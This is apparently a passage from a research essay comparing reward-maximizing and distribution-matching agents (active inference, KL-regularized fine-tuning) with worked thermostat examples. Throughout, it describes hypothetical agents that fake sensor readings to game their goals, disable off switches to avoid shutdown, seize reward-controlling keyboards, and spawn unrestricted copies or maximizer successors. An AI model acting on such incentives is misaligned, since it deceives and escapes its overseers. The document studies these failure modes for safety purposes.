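Several published designs define goals over observations, as the premise assumes. Millidge and colleagues encode an agent's goals as a "desire distribution" over observations, and Hafner and colleagues give their agent a preferred distribution over its sensory inputs. The latter target also covers the agent's beliefs, but those too can differ from the actual state of the room.

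An agent could plausibly control its own observations, because its sensors are part of the world it acts on and they have faults. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving.

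### The delusion box

The best-known version of the argument concerns agents that maximize a utility. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place a *delusion box* between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also writes a small program for the box. The box runs this program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then ask what four idealized agents, with unlimited computing power, would do with the box:

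| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Replaces every reward with the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, as soon as possible | Writes those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids using it consistently |

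The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, and it expects an average reward r without using the box. Trying to use the box earns at least P on average, while not using it earns at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1 / (2 − r), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is about 0.67 if r is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r is 0.9. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as informal arguments, not as theorems.

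The prediction-seeking agent closely resembles the surprise minimizer, and the delusion box lets it create a dark room anywhere. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) extends the comparison to reward maximizers, for which any high-reward state is a dark room because the agent will try to stay in it. In Chen's example, an agent rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes soils clean ones so that it can keep washing. This agent exploits a badly chosen reward but doesn't tamper with a sensor, since the clothes really do get dirty and then clean. An agent with a delusion box could instead fake those observations without changing the clothes.

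### What a matcher would fake

Take again the controller with the weak heater, which makes half of all hours comfortable by heating and a tenth by doing nothing, but suppose that its target of 0.9 now applies to readings. The table compares its divergence with the score of a maximizer that earns one point per comfortable reading:

| Behaviour | Comfortable hours | Comfortable readings | Reward per hour | Divergence from target |
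|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.511 |
| Fake a comfortable reading every hour | 10% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.105 |
| Fake comfortable readings in nine hours out of ten | 10% | 90% | 0.9 | 0 |

The maximizer fakes a perfect record and the matcher fakes a realistic one. The room is equally cold in both cases.

The matcher has an advantage when the heater works well. If honest heating can make 90% of hours comfortable, its divergence is zero and faking can't improve on it, whereas a maximizer would still gain by faking the remaining 10%. But for the matcher, honest heating only ties with faking, so any downside to heating makes faking the better option. Suppose the target also gives a probability of 0.9 to an hour of low electricity use, and honest heating keeps use low in only half of hours. Honest heating then has a divergence of at least 0.511, compared with 0.105 for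 leaving the heater off and faking the temperature readings.

A maximizer's fakes are often easy to spot. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. Even 50 comfortable readings in a row would look suspicious to someone who expected one chilly hour in ten, because such a run would occur by chance only 0.5% of the time. A matcher's fake readings can have exactly the distribution the designer requested, in which case no statistical test of those readings alone can distinguish tampering from success.

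A second thermometer would reveal that both agents are faking their readings. If the room is comfortable in 10% of hours and the matcher's fakes are unrelated to the room, the two thermometers agree only 18% of the time. This check works as long as the agent can't reach the second thermometer. If it can, adding that thermometer to the target would make matters worse, because the agent would then have a reason to fake both readings and make them agree.

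A broader target also makes faking harder. An agent can easily fake one temperature reading, but to fake camera images of the whole house it needs a detailed simulator, or at least a recording of a good month. It would also stop seeing the real house. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeking agent can replace the reward and still watch the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. A matcher whose target covers all its sensors would have to do the same. Blindness deters it only if it still needs to see something, such as a threat to the simulator.

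### Good priors and conflicting preferences

The same problem arises for a paperclip maker, a common example of an agent with one simple goal. This agent has no direct access to the world, so it might represent its goal as "I observe that the world has as many paperclips as it could have". It could then connect its sensors to a simulator that takes few resources to run and shows it an endless stream of fictional paperclips.

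Supporters of active inference can reply, as they did about the dark room, that evolution gives living things good priors, because an animal that could make itself feel fed without eating would starve. But evolution can select only against ways of faking observations that an animal's ancestors encountered. In a 1954 experiment that Everitt and colleagues describe, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. They quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep.

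The evolutionary reply also treats preferences as settled, although people are often unsure what they want. One proposal is that this uncertainty protects against self-deception. Suppose Alice wants to succeed, but can judge her success only by how successful she feels. A rejection would hurt, so she applies to a university that is sure to accept her instead of a prestigious one. Then she feels guilty, because a friend might think less of her for not trying. The guilt makes her apply to the prestigious university after all, and she ends up more successful than if she had only protected her feelings. In active inference terms, Alice has two target distributions and draws one at random for each decision.

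Alice's wish to impress her friend helps because the friend's opinion is harder for her to control than her own, so the example doesn't show that conflict between her preferences protects her. If she could just as easily lie to the friend, or imagine the friend's approval, one fantasy would satisfy both preferences. Similarly, a controller with two targets would be no safer if it could fake the readings for both. It would be safer if one target depended on an instrument it couldn't tamper with, whether or not the targets conflicted.

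Critics of the proposal also object that active inference doesn't treat all preferences as settled, since in layered models only the deepest ones, such as those about body temperature, stay fixed. Another objection is that two goals may amount to a single utility function. This is right if the agent always weighs them in the same proportions, and an agent with the combined goal could still get a perfect score by faking its observations.

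Another objection is that people often deceive themselves, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the actual state of the world. The proposal's defender agrees that self-deception is common but asks why people don't deceive themselves to the point of death. Caring about the actual state of the world is a simpler explanation than conflict. But to build an agent that cares in this way, a designer needs a target that refers to the world rather than to the agent's evidence about it.

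### Targets over hidden states

The obvious way to do this is to define the target over hidden states. The controller's target then assigns probability 0.9 to the room being comfortable, whatever the thermometer reads. If the controller correctly models the effect of warming the thermometer, it predicts that this plan gives only a 10% chance of a comfortable room. The plan's divergence from the target is 1.758, compared with 0.511 for heating the room, so the controller heats the room.

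Hibbard proposed the same remedy for reward maximizers: a utility function computed from the agent's model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid tampering, but warns that the agent's model must be accurate, because someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that an agent that minimizes its divergence from preferred states will reach its goal only to the extent that its beliefs reflect its environment. They also note that how to specify a target has received "hardly any attention". Their experiments can't show what happens when tampering makes an agent's beliefs wrong, because their agents see exactly where they are.

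A small gap in the model is enough to make the remedy fail. Suppose the controller believes that its thermometer is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and its model doesn't include the possibility that someone is warming the thermometer. It starts out 90% sure that the room is cold. One fake reading of "comfortable" raises its probability that the room is comfortable from 10% to 50%, a second to 90%, and a third to 98.8%. If this controller warms the thermometer by accident, it will conclude that doing so makes the room comfortable, and it will then tamper with the thermometer because of that false belief.

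The gap can also come from how a designer specifies the preferred state. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes a robotics method that uses the agent's own inference model to derive preferred states from examples of preferred observations. If that model maps a tidy room and a photograph of one to the same state, the agent can meet its target by holding up the photograph.

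Everitt and colleagues identify a further difficulty with an agent that learns its model by predicting observations. In their example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick fake diamonds over its own view. Because the agent can later clear its view, a model that predicts future observations must still track the real diamonds. If the agent could never clear its view, the real diamonds would not affect anything it saw, and the model could predict its observations without representing them. The same applies to a controller that permanently seals its thermometer inside a warm box.

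### When the agent's model changes

A target over hidden states refers to variables inside the agent's model, and the meaning of those variables can change as the agent learns. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that depends only on these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment has changed.

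If this happened to the controller, it would aim to keep the room cold 90% of the time, as if a designer had swapped the two probabilities in its target. But the numbers in the target would be unchanged, so checking them for edits would not reveal the problem.

Subtler changes cause a problem only for matching agents. Suppose the model learns to distinguish two kinds of comfortable room, dry and damp. The old target gave "comfortable" a probability of 0.9 but didn't specify how to divide it between them. If the agent splits it equally, a room that is comfortable and dry 90% of the time now has a divergence of 0.624 from the target, and the agent has a reason to make the room damp for half of that time. A reward maximizer could give both kinds of comfort one point and behave as before. The designer can avoid the problem by defining the target over the broad category, but then someone has to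 identify that category in each new model.

Some changes to an agent's model of the world leave no clear way to translate its goal into the new model. The goal of doing what the householder wants is well defined while the agent models the householder as having one consistent set of wishes, but it becomes unclear when the agent learns that people's wishes conflict and depend on the situation. Researchers call this kind of change an *ontological crisis*.

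Everitt and colleagues compare two ways for an agent to respond to future changes in its model. An agent that takes these changes into account may try to keep its present model, since it might pursue something else if it had a different one. That protects the goal but could prevent the agent from learning. An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no incentive to preserve it, but it also won't protect the meaning of its goal, so somebody else has to update the target whenever the model changes.

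### Information gain

The knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to the delusion box suggests another remedy, which is to reward the agent for learning about the world. A pure matcher already has information gain inside its divergence, so it gets no separate reward for learning. Millidge and colleagues write the divergence of its readings as

KL(readings ‖ target) = (average divergence of the readings from the target, given the state) − (information gain)

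This comes to 0.325 − 0.325 = 0 with a good heater and an accurate thermometer, and 0 − 0 = 0 with a simulator that produces the right proportion of comfortable readings at random. The honest agent learns more, but its readings diverge more in each state of the room by exactly the same amount, so the matcher has no preference between the two.

Expected free energy counts information gain separately, so it does distinguish them:

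| Behaviour | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat well, with the room comfortable 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Heat weakly, with the room comfortable 50% of the time | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Fake a comfortable reading every hour | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Fake comfortable readings at random, 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

An agent with the good heater doesn't tamper with its thermometer, but one with the weak heater fakes a comfortable reading every hour, as the reward maximizer did. Faking starts when the heater can make only about 74% of hours comfortable. Information gain therefore protects the sensors when the agent can come close to its target by actually heating, and fails when faking would help the agent most.

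The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from the delusion box because it writes the box's program itself. But it could spend a long time learning about a simulator that someone else built, which could have rules and places to discover, as a video game does. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would not tamper with its sensors, but it would also have no reason to do a task like keeping a house warm.

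Wanting to learn can encourage tampering. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that doesn't know whether its reward tracks what its operators want or just the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which.

### Remedies designed for reward maximizers

The paper's solution to the keyboard problem is an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. A matcher could use the same rule if it were unsure whether its target described the readings or the room. For the controller with the weak heater, heating has a divergence of 0.511 on either interpretation. Realistic faking has a divergence of 0 if the target describes the readings and 1.758 if it describes the room. A controller that was 80% sure the target described the readings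 would fake them if it judged plans by their average divergence, because faking averages 0.352. If it judged plans by their worst case, it would heat the room, because 0.511 is lower than 1.758. This works only if the controller still considers the room interpretation plausible enough to count.

Some of the other remedies have counterparts for matchers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward a judge gives from the reward the agent observes, which tampering can distort. A target over hidden states relies on a similar separation between the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading. Everitt and colleagues also discuss rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that a designer can withhold reward from any history that includes tampering. A matcher's target could also cover actions and give almost no probability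 to touching the thermometer. If the actual distribution comes first in the divergence, the penalty for touching it regularly would be severe. But the designer would have to anticipate each method of tampering, including those that don't involve touching the thermometer. Everitt and colleagues note that a history-based reward strict enough to allow only one policy would be pointless, since programming that policy directly would usually be easier.

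A more recent remedy is harder to transfer. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an overseer judges whether each action looks good for the long term, but rewards that arrive later do not reinforce the action. An agent therefore gains nothing by sabotaging a sensor in one step to collect false rewards in later steps, even if nobody could have detected the sabotage. David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, because an agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step.

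A matcher with a target over whole runs judges each action by its effect on the entire run. This lets it keep track of when a cool hour is due, and also gives it a reason to spend an hour rigging the thermometer. Scoring each step separately would remove the incentive to rig the thermometer for later gain, but we could no longer rely on the controller to carry out a plan that spans many hours.

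## Whether a reachable target removes the pursuit of excess and power

A distribution matcher has one clear advantage over most reward maximizers, which is that it can finish its task. Once its actual distribution equals its target, it has nothing left to improve, whereas an agent that earns a point for every paperclip can always make another. An agent has no reason to pursue more money, energy or control if they can't bring it any closer to its goal.

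Whether this works in practice depends on the numbers in the target. Suppose one controller has a target of 0.99 for comfortable hours and another has a target of 0.999999:

| Chance that an hour is comfortable | Divergence, target 0.99 | Divergence, target 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |

At 95% comfort, the first controller would still gain from a better heater. At 99% it has nothing more to gain, and at 100% it has a slight reason to let the room get cold now and then. The second controller doesn't reach its target until the room is uncomfortable for only one hour in about 114 years, so at 99.9% it would still gain from a spare heater, a backup power supply and perhaps a lock on the door.

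This incentive weakens slowly. If the room is uncomfortable with probability q and the target gives discomfort a probability ε, then a small cut in q lowers the divergence by the size of the cut times

ln( q / (1 − q) ) − ln( ε / (1 − ε) )

For the second controller, this factor is 9.2 at 99% comfort, 6.9 at 99.9% and 4.6 at 99.99%. It eventually reaches zero, whereas a maximizer that earns one point per comfortable hour values every cut in q at the same rate. But designers are most likely to choose a number like 0.999999 for the outcomes they care about most, and the advantage is smallest in those cases.

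The agent must also be able to reach its target, or it will never be finished. Hafner and colleagues note that the environment may make the target impossible to reach.

### Homeostatic goals

Living bodies are the natural model for an agent whose goals can be fully met. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argue that AI systems should have homeostatic goals, each with a preferred range. Eating too much harms the eater, for example, so excess defeats the purpose of eating as well as interfering with other goals. They propose giving an agent several such goals, with a penalty for each that grows with the square of the distance from its set point. The agent would then attend to whichever need was furthest from its set point, and rest when it had met them all. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that every animal can balance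 several objectives, but current AI systems have no mechanism that selects for this ability.

A squared penalty limits how much of something the agent wants, but not how precisely it wants to control it. Suppose the set point is 20 degrees. The squared penalty is, apart from a constant and a scale, the surprisal of the temperature under a bell-shaped target centred on 20. An agent that minimizes it is therefore a surprise minimizer, and it wants exactly 20 degrees all the time. A distribution matcher with the same target wants the temperature to vary. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the actual temperature also follows a bell curve centred on 20, the two scores are:

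| Standard deviation of the room's temperature | Average squared penalty | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 4 | 0.807 |
| 1 degree | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.25 | 0.318 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.01 | 1.808 |

The homeostatic agent keeps tightening its control, while the matcher stops at 1 degree. Critics of homeostatic goals make a similar point about an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It has no use for a 101st, but it might build a fortress around the bin to make theft slightly less likely. Defenders reply that the fortress would use up resources the agent needs for its other goals. That is a good reply if the agent has other goals and the fortress competes with them. A matcher that wanted the count to be right 99% of the time would have less reason to build a fortress.

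Experiments have tested whether AI systems can pursue homeostatic goals at all. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, placed agents on a grid of 25 tiles with food. In one version more food was always better, in another the agent lost points for eating too little or too much, and in a third it had to keep both food and drink within range. The table gives average scores for layouts that the agents had not seen in training. DQN is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here in its simplest version and after about a million training steps:

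| Agent | Unlimited food | Food within a range | Food and drink within a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini did almost perfectly when more was better, but no better than chance when they had to eat enough without eating too much. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. Because the scores combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, we can't tell from them which mistake the agents made. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also had only one test run of 400 steps.

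*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only the relevant quantities and rewards, as text. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, an earlier account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes how two models behaved. Both mostly succeeded with one homeostatic goal. With two such goals, both began well but then pushed one quantity far past its set point and sometimes neglected the other. One model consumed more at each step than at the step before. These failures began well before the conversation history filled the models' context windows.

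Pihlakas and colleagues compare the models to runaway optimizers, but they also suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. If so, the excess came from repetition rather than the pursuit of more. Either way, giving the models a bounded goal did not keep their behaviour within bounds. The reward peaked at the set point, so the experiments tested homeostatic goals but not distribution matching.

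### Resources and staying switched on

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Its best-known statement is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that agents which pursue survival and resources are likely to come into conflict with people, and traces this danger to reward maximization. If maximization is the source, an agent that matches a desired distribution instead might avoid the danger.

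Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims that often go together: that power would help most agents reach their goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that most would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments don't establish the third claim.

Power also helps a matcher, but only up to a point. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as a larger set of available lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, which a matcher doesn't do, but any agent that picks the best available lottery and sticks to its plan can't do worse with a larger set. A matcher stops benefiting once the set includes its target, whereas a maximizer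 does best when it can make its favourite outcome certain, which may take almost absolute control. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of getting that much power, and a matcher with a modest target doesn't need that much.

The argument for self-preservation still applies, almost unchanged, to an agent with a reachable target. Pihlakas and Three Laws expect homeostatic agents to accept interruption more readily than maximizers, but a reachable target alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose a controller's target is a 99% chance of comfort in each hour of a day, and it can match this as long as it is running. There is a 5% chance that the householder will switch it off before the day starts, which would reduce the chance of comfort to 10% in each hour. The divergence from the target over the whole day is then 4.39 nats, but it would be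 zero if the controller could disable the switch. The controller has no incentive to seek more heat once it meets its target, but it does have an incentive to stay on so that it can keep meeting it.

The designer could account for the switch by including in the target a 5% chance of a day with the heating off. The controller then has no reason to interfere with a householder who uses the switch that often. But if the householder never used the switch, the divergence would be 0.051, and the controller would have a slight reason to provoke a shutdown.

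Another argument that agents will tend to preserve themselves is based on counting possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals. An agent that is switched off has only one possible outcome, while one that stays on can still reach many, so most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour staying on. If nine of ten outcomes require the agent to be on and rewards are assigned at random, the best outcome will be one of those nine 90% of the time.

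A matcher can avoid shutdown even more often than a maximizer. Suppose it has to commit to staying on or switching off, and can mix the nine outcomes freely if it stays on. The lowest divergence it can reach on either branch is −ln of the total probability that the target gives that branch, so it takes the branch with more probability. If every possible target is equally likely, shutdown has more than half the probability in only one target out of 512. The matcher therefore stays on in 99.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the maximizer. A matcher that could randomize between the two branches would shut down with the probability its target specified, which is 10% on average.

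Turner and Tadepalli show that such results don't require optimal agents. The agents' decision-making only has to be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect an agent from one outcome to another. Matchers seem to qualify, because KL divergence doesn't depend on how outcomes are labeled. If a designer swaps the target probabilities of two equally available outcomes, the agent's treatment of them swaps too.

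Thorstad has two objections to counting arguments that also apply here. First, the count depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the single "off" state is replaced by a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep, then by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. Second, even if most possible goals favour staying on, this is little evidence about the goal of a particular agent. If the designer gives shutdown a probability of 0.9, the agent will switch itself off 90% of the time, whatever other targets would have led it to do. Both objections are sound. The count is still a useful warning to designers, because a target written without shutdown in mind will probably give it almost no probability.

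Whether an agent that pursues power would disempower humanity depends on what else it cares about. Thorstad points out that money would help with many goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. A matcher that has met its target, and expects to keep meeting it, has no need to disempower anyone. A matcher that falls short will refrain from doing so only if its target covers what happens to other people.

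### Satisficers and maximizers

An older proposal for avoiding excess is the *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one whose target is an expected nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, without counting them obsessively. Armstrong argues that such an agent could easily become dangerous. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so turning itself into one may be the simplest way for the satisficer to reach its target.

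In one reader's example, a game-show contestant gets eight paperclips for losing a coin toss. If the contestant wins, the host offers nine paperclips, then ten if the contestant refuses the nine. A satisficer with a threshold of nine would accept the first offer, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine, so the satisficer can reach its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer. It could also do so without rewriting itself if it chose a whole strategy before the toss, but it would then act just as a maximizer would.

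Part of the problem is that the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips. This satisficer would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Another reader suggested an agent that is content only if the expected number is between 8 and 11. This agent would miss its target by becoming a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range.

Overshooting the target also raises a distribution matcher's divergence, but that doesn't always stop it from creating a maximizer. If the controller with a target of 0.99 already achieves 99%, handing over to a maximizer that makes every hour comfortable would raise its divergence from 0 to 0.010. If it is stuck at 95%, the same handover would lower its divergence from 0.041 to 0.010. The handover lowers divergence whenever the controller achieves less than about 97.3%. A successor with the same target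 and a better heater could lower it further, but a maximizer may be easier to build.

Penalizing effort doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent with 100 paperclips in a bin is "lazy", meaning it receives a small penalty for every action. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would build the fortress. The design could require any copy to keep all the original's goals, including its limits, but bounded goals don't ensure this by themselves.

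A threshold also does not determine which acceptable option the agent will choose, and neither does a target distribution if the agent can reach zero divergence in several ways. If the target covers only the temperature, a controller that simply heats the room and one that locks the householder out so that nobody can open a window can match it equally well.

### Terms that reward influence directly

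Some objectives reward influence for its own sake, not just as a means to a target. *Empowerment* measures how much information flows from an agent's actions to its future inputs. Suppose an agent has four levers and each turns on a different light. If it pulls them equally often, the lights carry 1.386 nats of information about which lever it pulled. Researchers call this *realized* empowerment, and it drops to zero if the agent always pulls the same lever. *Potential* empowerment is the most information that the levers could carry, so it stays at 1.386 nats whether or not the agent uses them. Both are zero if the lights come on at random or if someone switches the agent off.

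An agent that simply maximizes potential empowerment therefore has a direct reason to protect its off switch. It also has a reason to keep acquiring levers as long as each new one controls its own light.

Empowerment has a different effect in the Action Perception Divergence. When the latent variables are the agent's actions, and the target correctly models which actions led to which inputs, the divergence is the preference term minus empowerment. Suppose the target makes the four lights equally likely. If the levers work and the agent pulls them equally often, the divergence is 1.386 − 1.386 = 0. If the levers do nothing and the lights come on at random, it is 0 − 0 = 0. The agent does not prefer having control, because control raises both terms equally. Under this objective, the agent's incentive to seek influence fades once its inputs match the target.

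The incentive to gain power doesn't fade if the target is too broad to reach. Hafner and colleagues use uniform preferences over inputs in their account of empowerment. If the target makes a thousand lights equally likely and the agent has working levers for only four, its divergence from the target is 5.52 nats. Four more levers, each controlling a new light, would lower the divergence to 4.83 nats, and each further doubling would reduce it by another 0.693 until the agent could produce all thousand.

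Hafner and colleagues recommend broad targets. They describe *niche seeking*, in which an agent settles into a part of its environment where it can predict its inputs and which it can "inhabit despite external perturbations". A more expressive model leads to a larger niche. A broad target helps keep the agent out of a dark room, but it is also harder to reach, which gives the agent more reason to extend its control. To the agent, a person who tries to move it or switch it off may be one of the perturbations.

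A bolder argument is that minimizing expected free energy is a form of instrumental convergence. The theory doesn't fix how far ahead an agent should plan, and an artificial agent might run indefinitely. Its total expected free energy would then be infinite, but it could always do better by learning to plan accurately further ahead. It would therefore keep acquiring knowledge and ability whatever its preferences were.

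The argument doesn't hold for every target. Risk and ambiguity can't be negative, so an agent that matches its target and has perfectly clear observations scores zero at every step, and therefore zero in total over any number of steps. Learning to plan better would improve this agent's score only if it expected to fall short later, and the same is true of any agent with a goal. If an agent wants information for its own sake, the information is one of its ends, so seeking it isn't instrumental convergence.

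The argument is stronger when observations are noisy. Ambiguity, unlike the reward for information, doesn't shrink as the agent learns about an unchanging world. If a controller's thermometer is right 90% of the time, every reading carries 0.325 nats of ambiguity, however well the controller knows the house. A perfect thermometer would remove that ambiguity, so the controller has a lasting reason to seek better instruments, even when the room is as comfortable as its target requires.

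An objective can reward people's influence rather than the agent's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose AI agents that increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals and manage the balance of power between people and AI. Their "cautious assessment" is that this might be safer than giving an agent a utility function to maximize directly. Such a controller would have a reason to keep the off switch working, because the switch is one of the householder's options. But there is no obvious level of human power at which the agent would be finished. It might also decide that it needs a lot of power itself to give people more, and whether it does depends largely on how the measure treats the balance between them.

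## Evidence from training language models toward a target distribution

Most of the comparisons so far use worked examples and small simulations. Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can train the same model either to maximize a reward or to match a distribution.

The usual recipe starts from a *reference model*, which already writes fluent text and gives each possible text x a probability π₀(x). A *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each text a score r(x). Engineers then adjust a copy of the reference model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

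J(π) = (expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from the reference model, and β sets its strength. For math and coding tasks, a program that checks answers often replaces the reward model.

### The target behind the penalty

This looks like reward maximization with a precaution added, but it is also exactly a matching objective. To see this, multiply the reference distribution by exp(r/β) and normalize the result:

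τ(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β × [ ln τ(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z ]. If we substitute this into J(π), the reference distribution cancels and leaves

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ τ)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best possible model is the one that matches τ. This is the exponential target from earlier, weighted by the reference model. (Here β is the weight on the penalty, so it divides the reward. In the earlier conversion it multiplied the reward.)

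Suppose a question has three possible answers: one that is clear, one that is terse but just as good, and one that is long and padded. The reward model gives the padded one a slightly higher score than the others.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.563 | 0.038 |
| Terse | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.282 | 0.019 |
| Padded | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.155 | 0.943 |

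The clear answer stays twice as likely as the terse one at both values of β, because their rewards are equal. The padded answer's extra half point of reward makes it a little more common when the penalty is strong and dominant when the penalty is weak. A pure reward maximizer would give the padded answer every time.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that this kind of training is a form of inference. They build on *control as inference*, an older framework that treats decision-making in general as probabilistic inference. In their account, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that a text is good, and the target is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the target is the distribution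 of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues contrast this with training on reward alone, in which the model should pick the single best action. The optimal model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They call this *distribution collapse* and cite cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation where models became less fluent and repeated themselves. A perfect reward would not prevent it. If one story were the best, the model would write only that story, which nobody would want.

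They then argue that the usual recipe succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Reward maximization without a divergence term makes models degenerate, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a target and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the usual recipe. This is good evidence that the divergence term keeps the text fluent and varied, but no evidence that the target is a good one, since someone still has to build people's preferences into it.

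Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from reward misspecification, and they note that models can exploit errors in a reward model. Later work often conflates the claim that matching preserves variety with the claim that it prevents a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but the evidence for the two is very different.

### How much variety matching preserves

Losing variety has practical drawbacks. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that training on checkable rewards often makes models less likely to solve a problem when they get many attempts, even as their accuracy on a single attempt improves.

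A KL penalty prevents complete collapse in a formal sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to matter, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show by comparing two answers x and y:

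τ(x) / τ(y) = ( π₀(x) / π₀(y) ) × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the target distribution makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model at every β, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe the loss of variety as "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL problem".

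In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. Across a range of penalties, in all but one run the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which it had favoured from the start. This is more extreme than the formula's target, which would keep the two numbers in their original proportions.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes an effect that could explain the overshoot. When two answers earn the same reward, ordinary gradient training without a penalty increases the lead of the more common one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for collapse. If a model can't represent its target exactly, a small β pushes it toward giving nearly the same correct answer every time.

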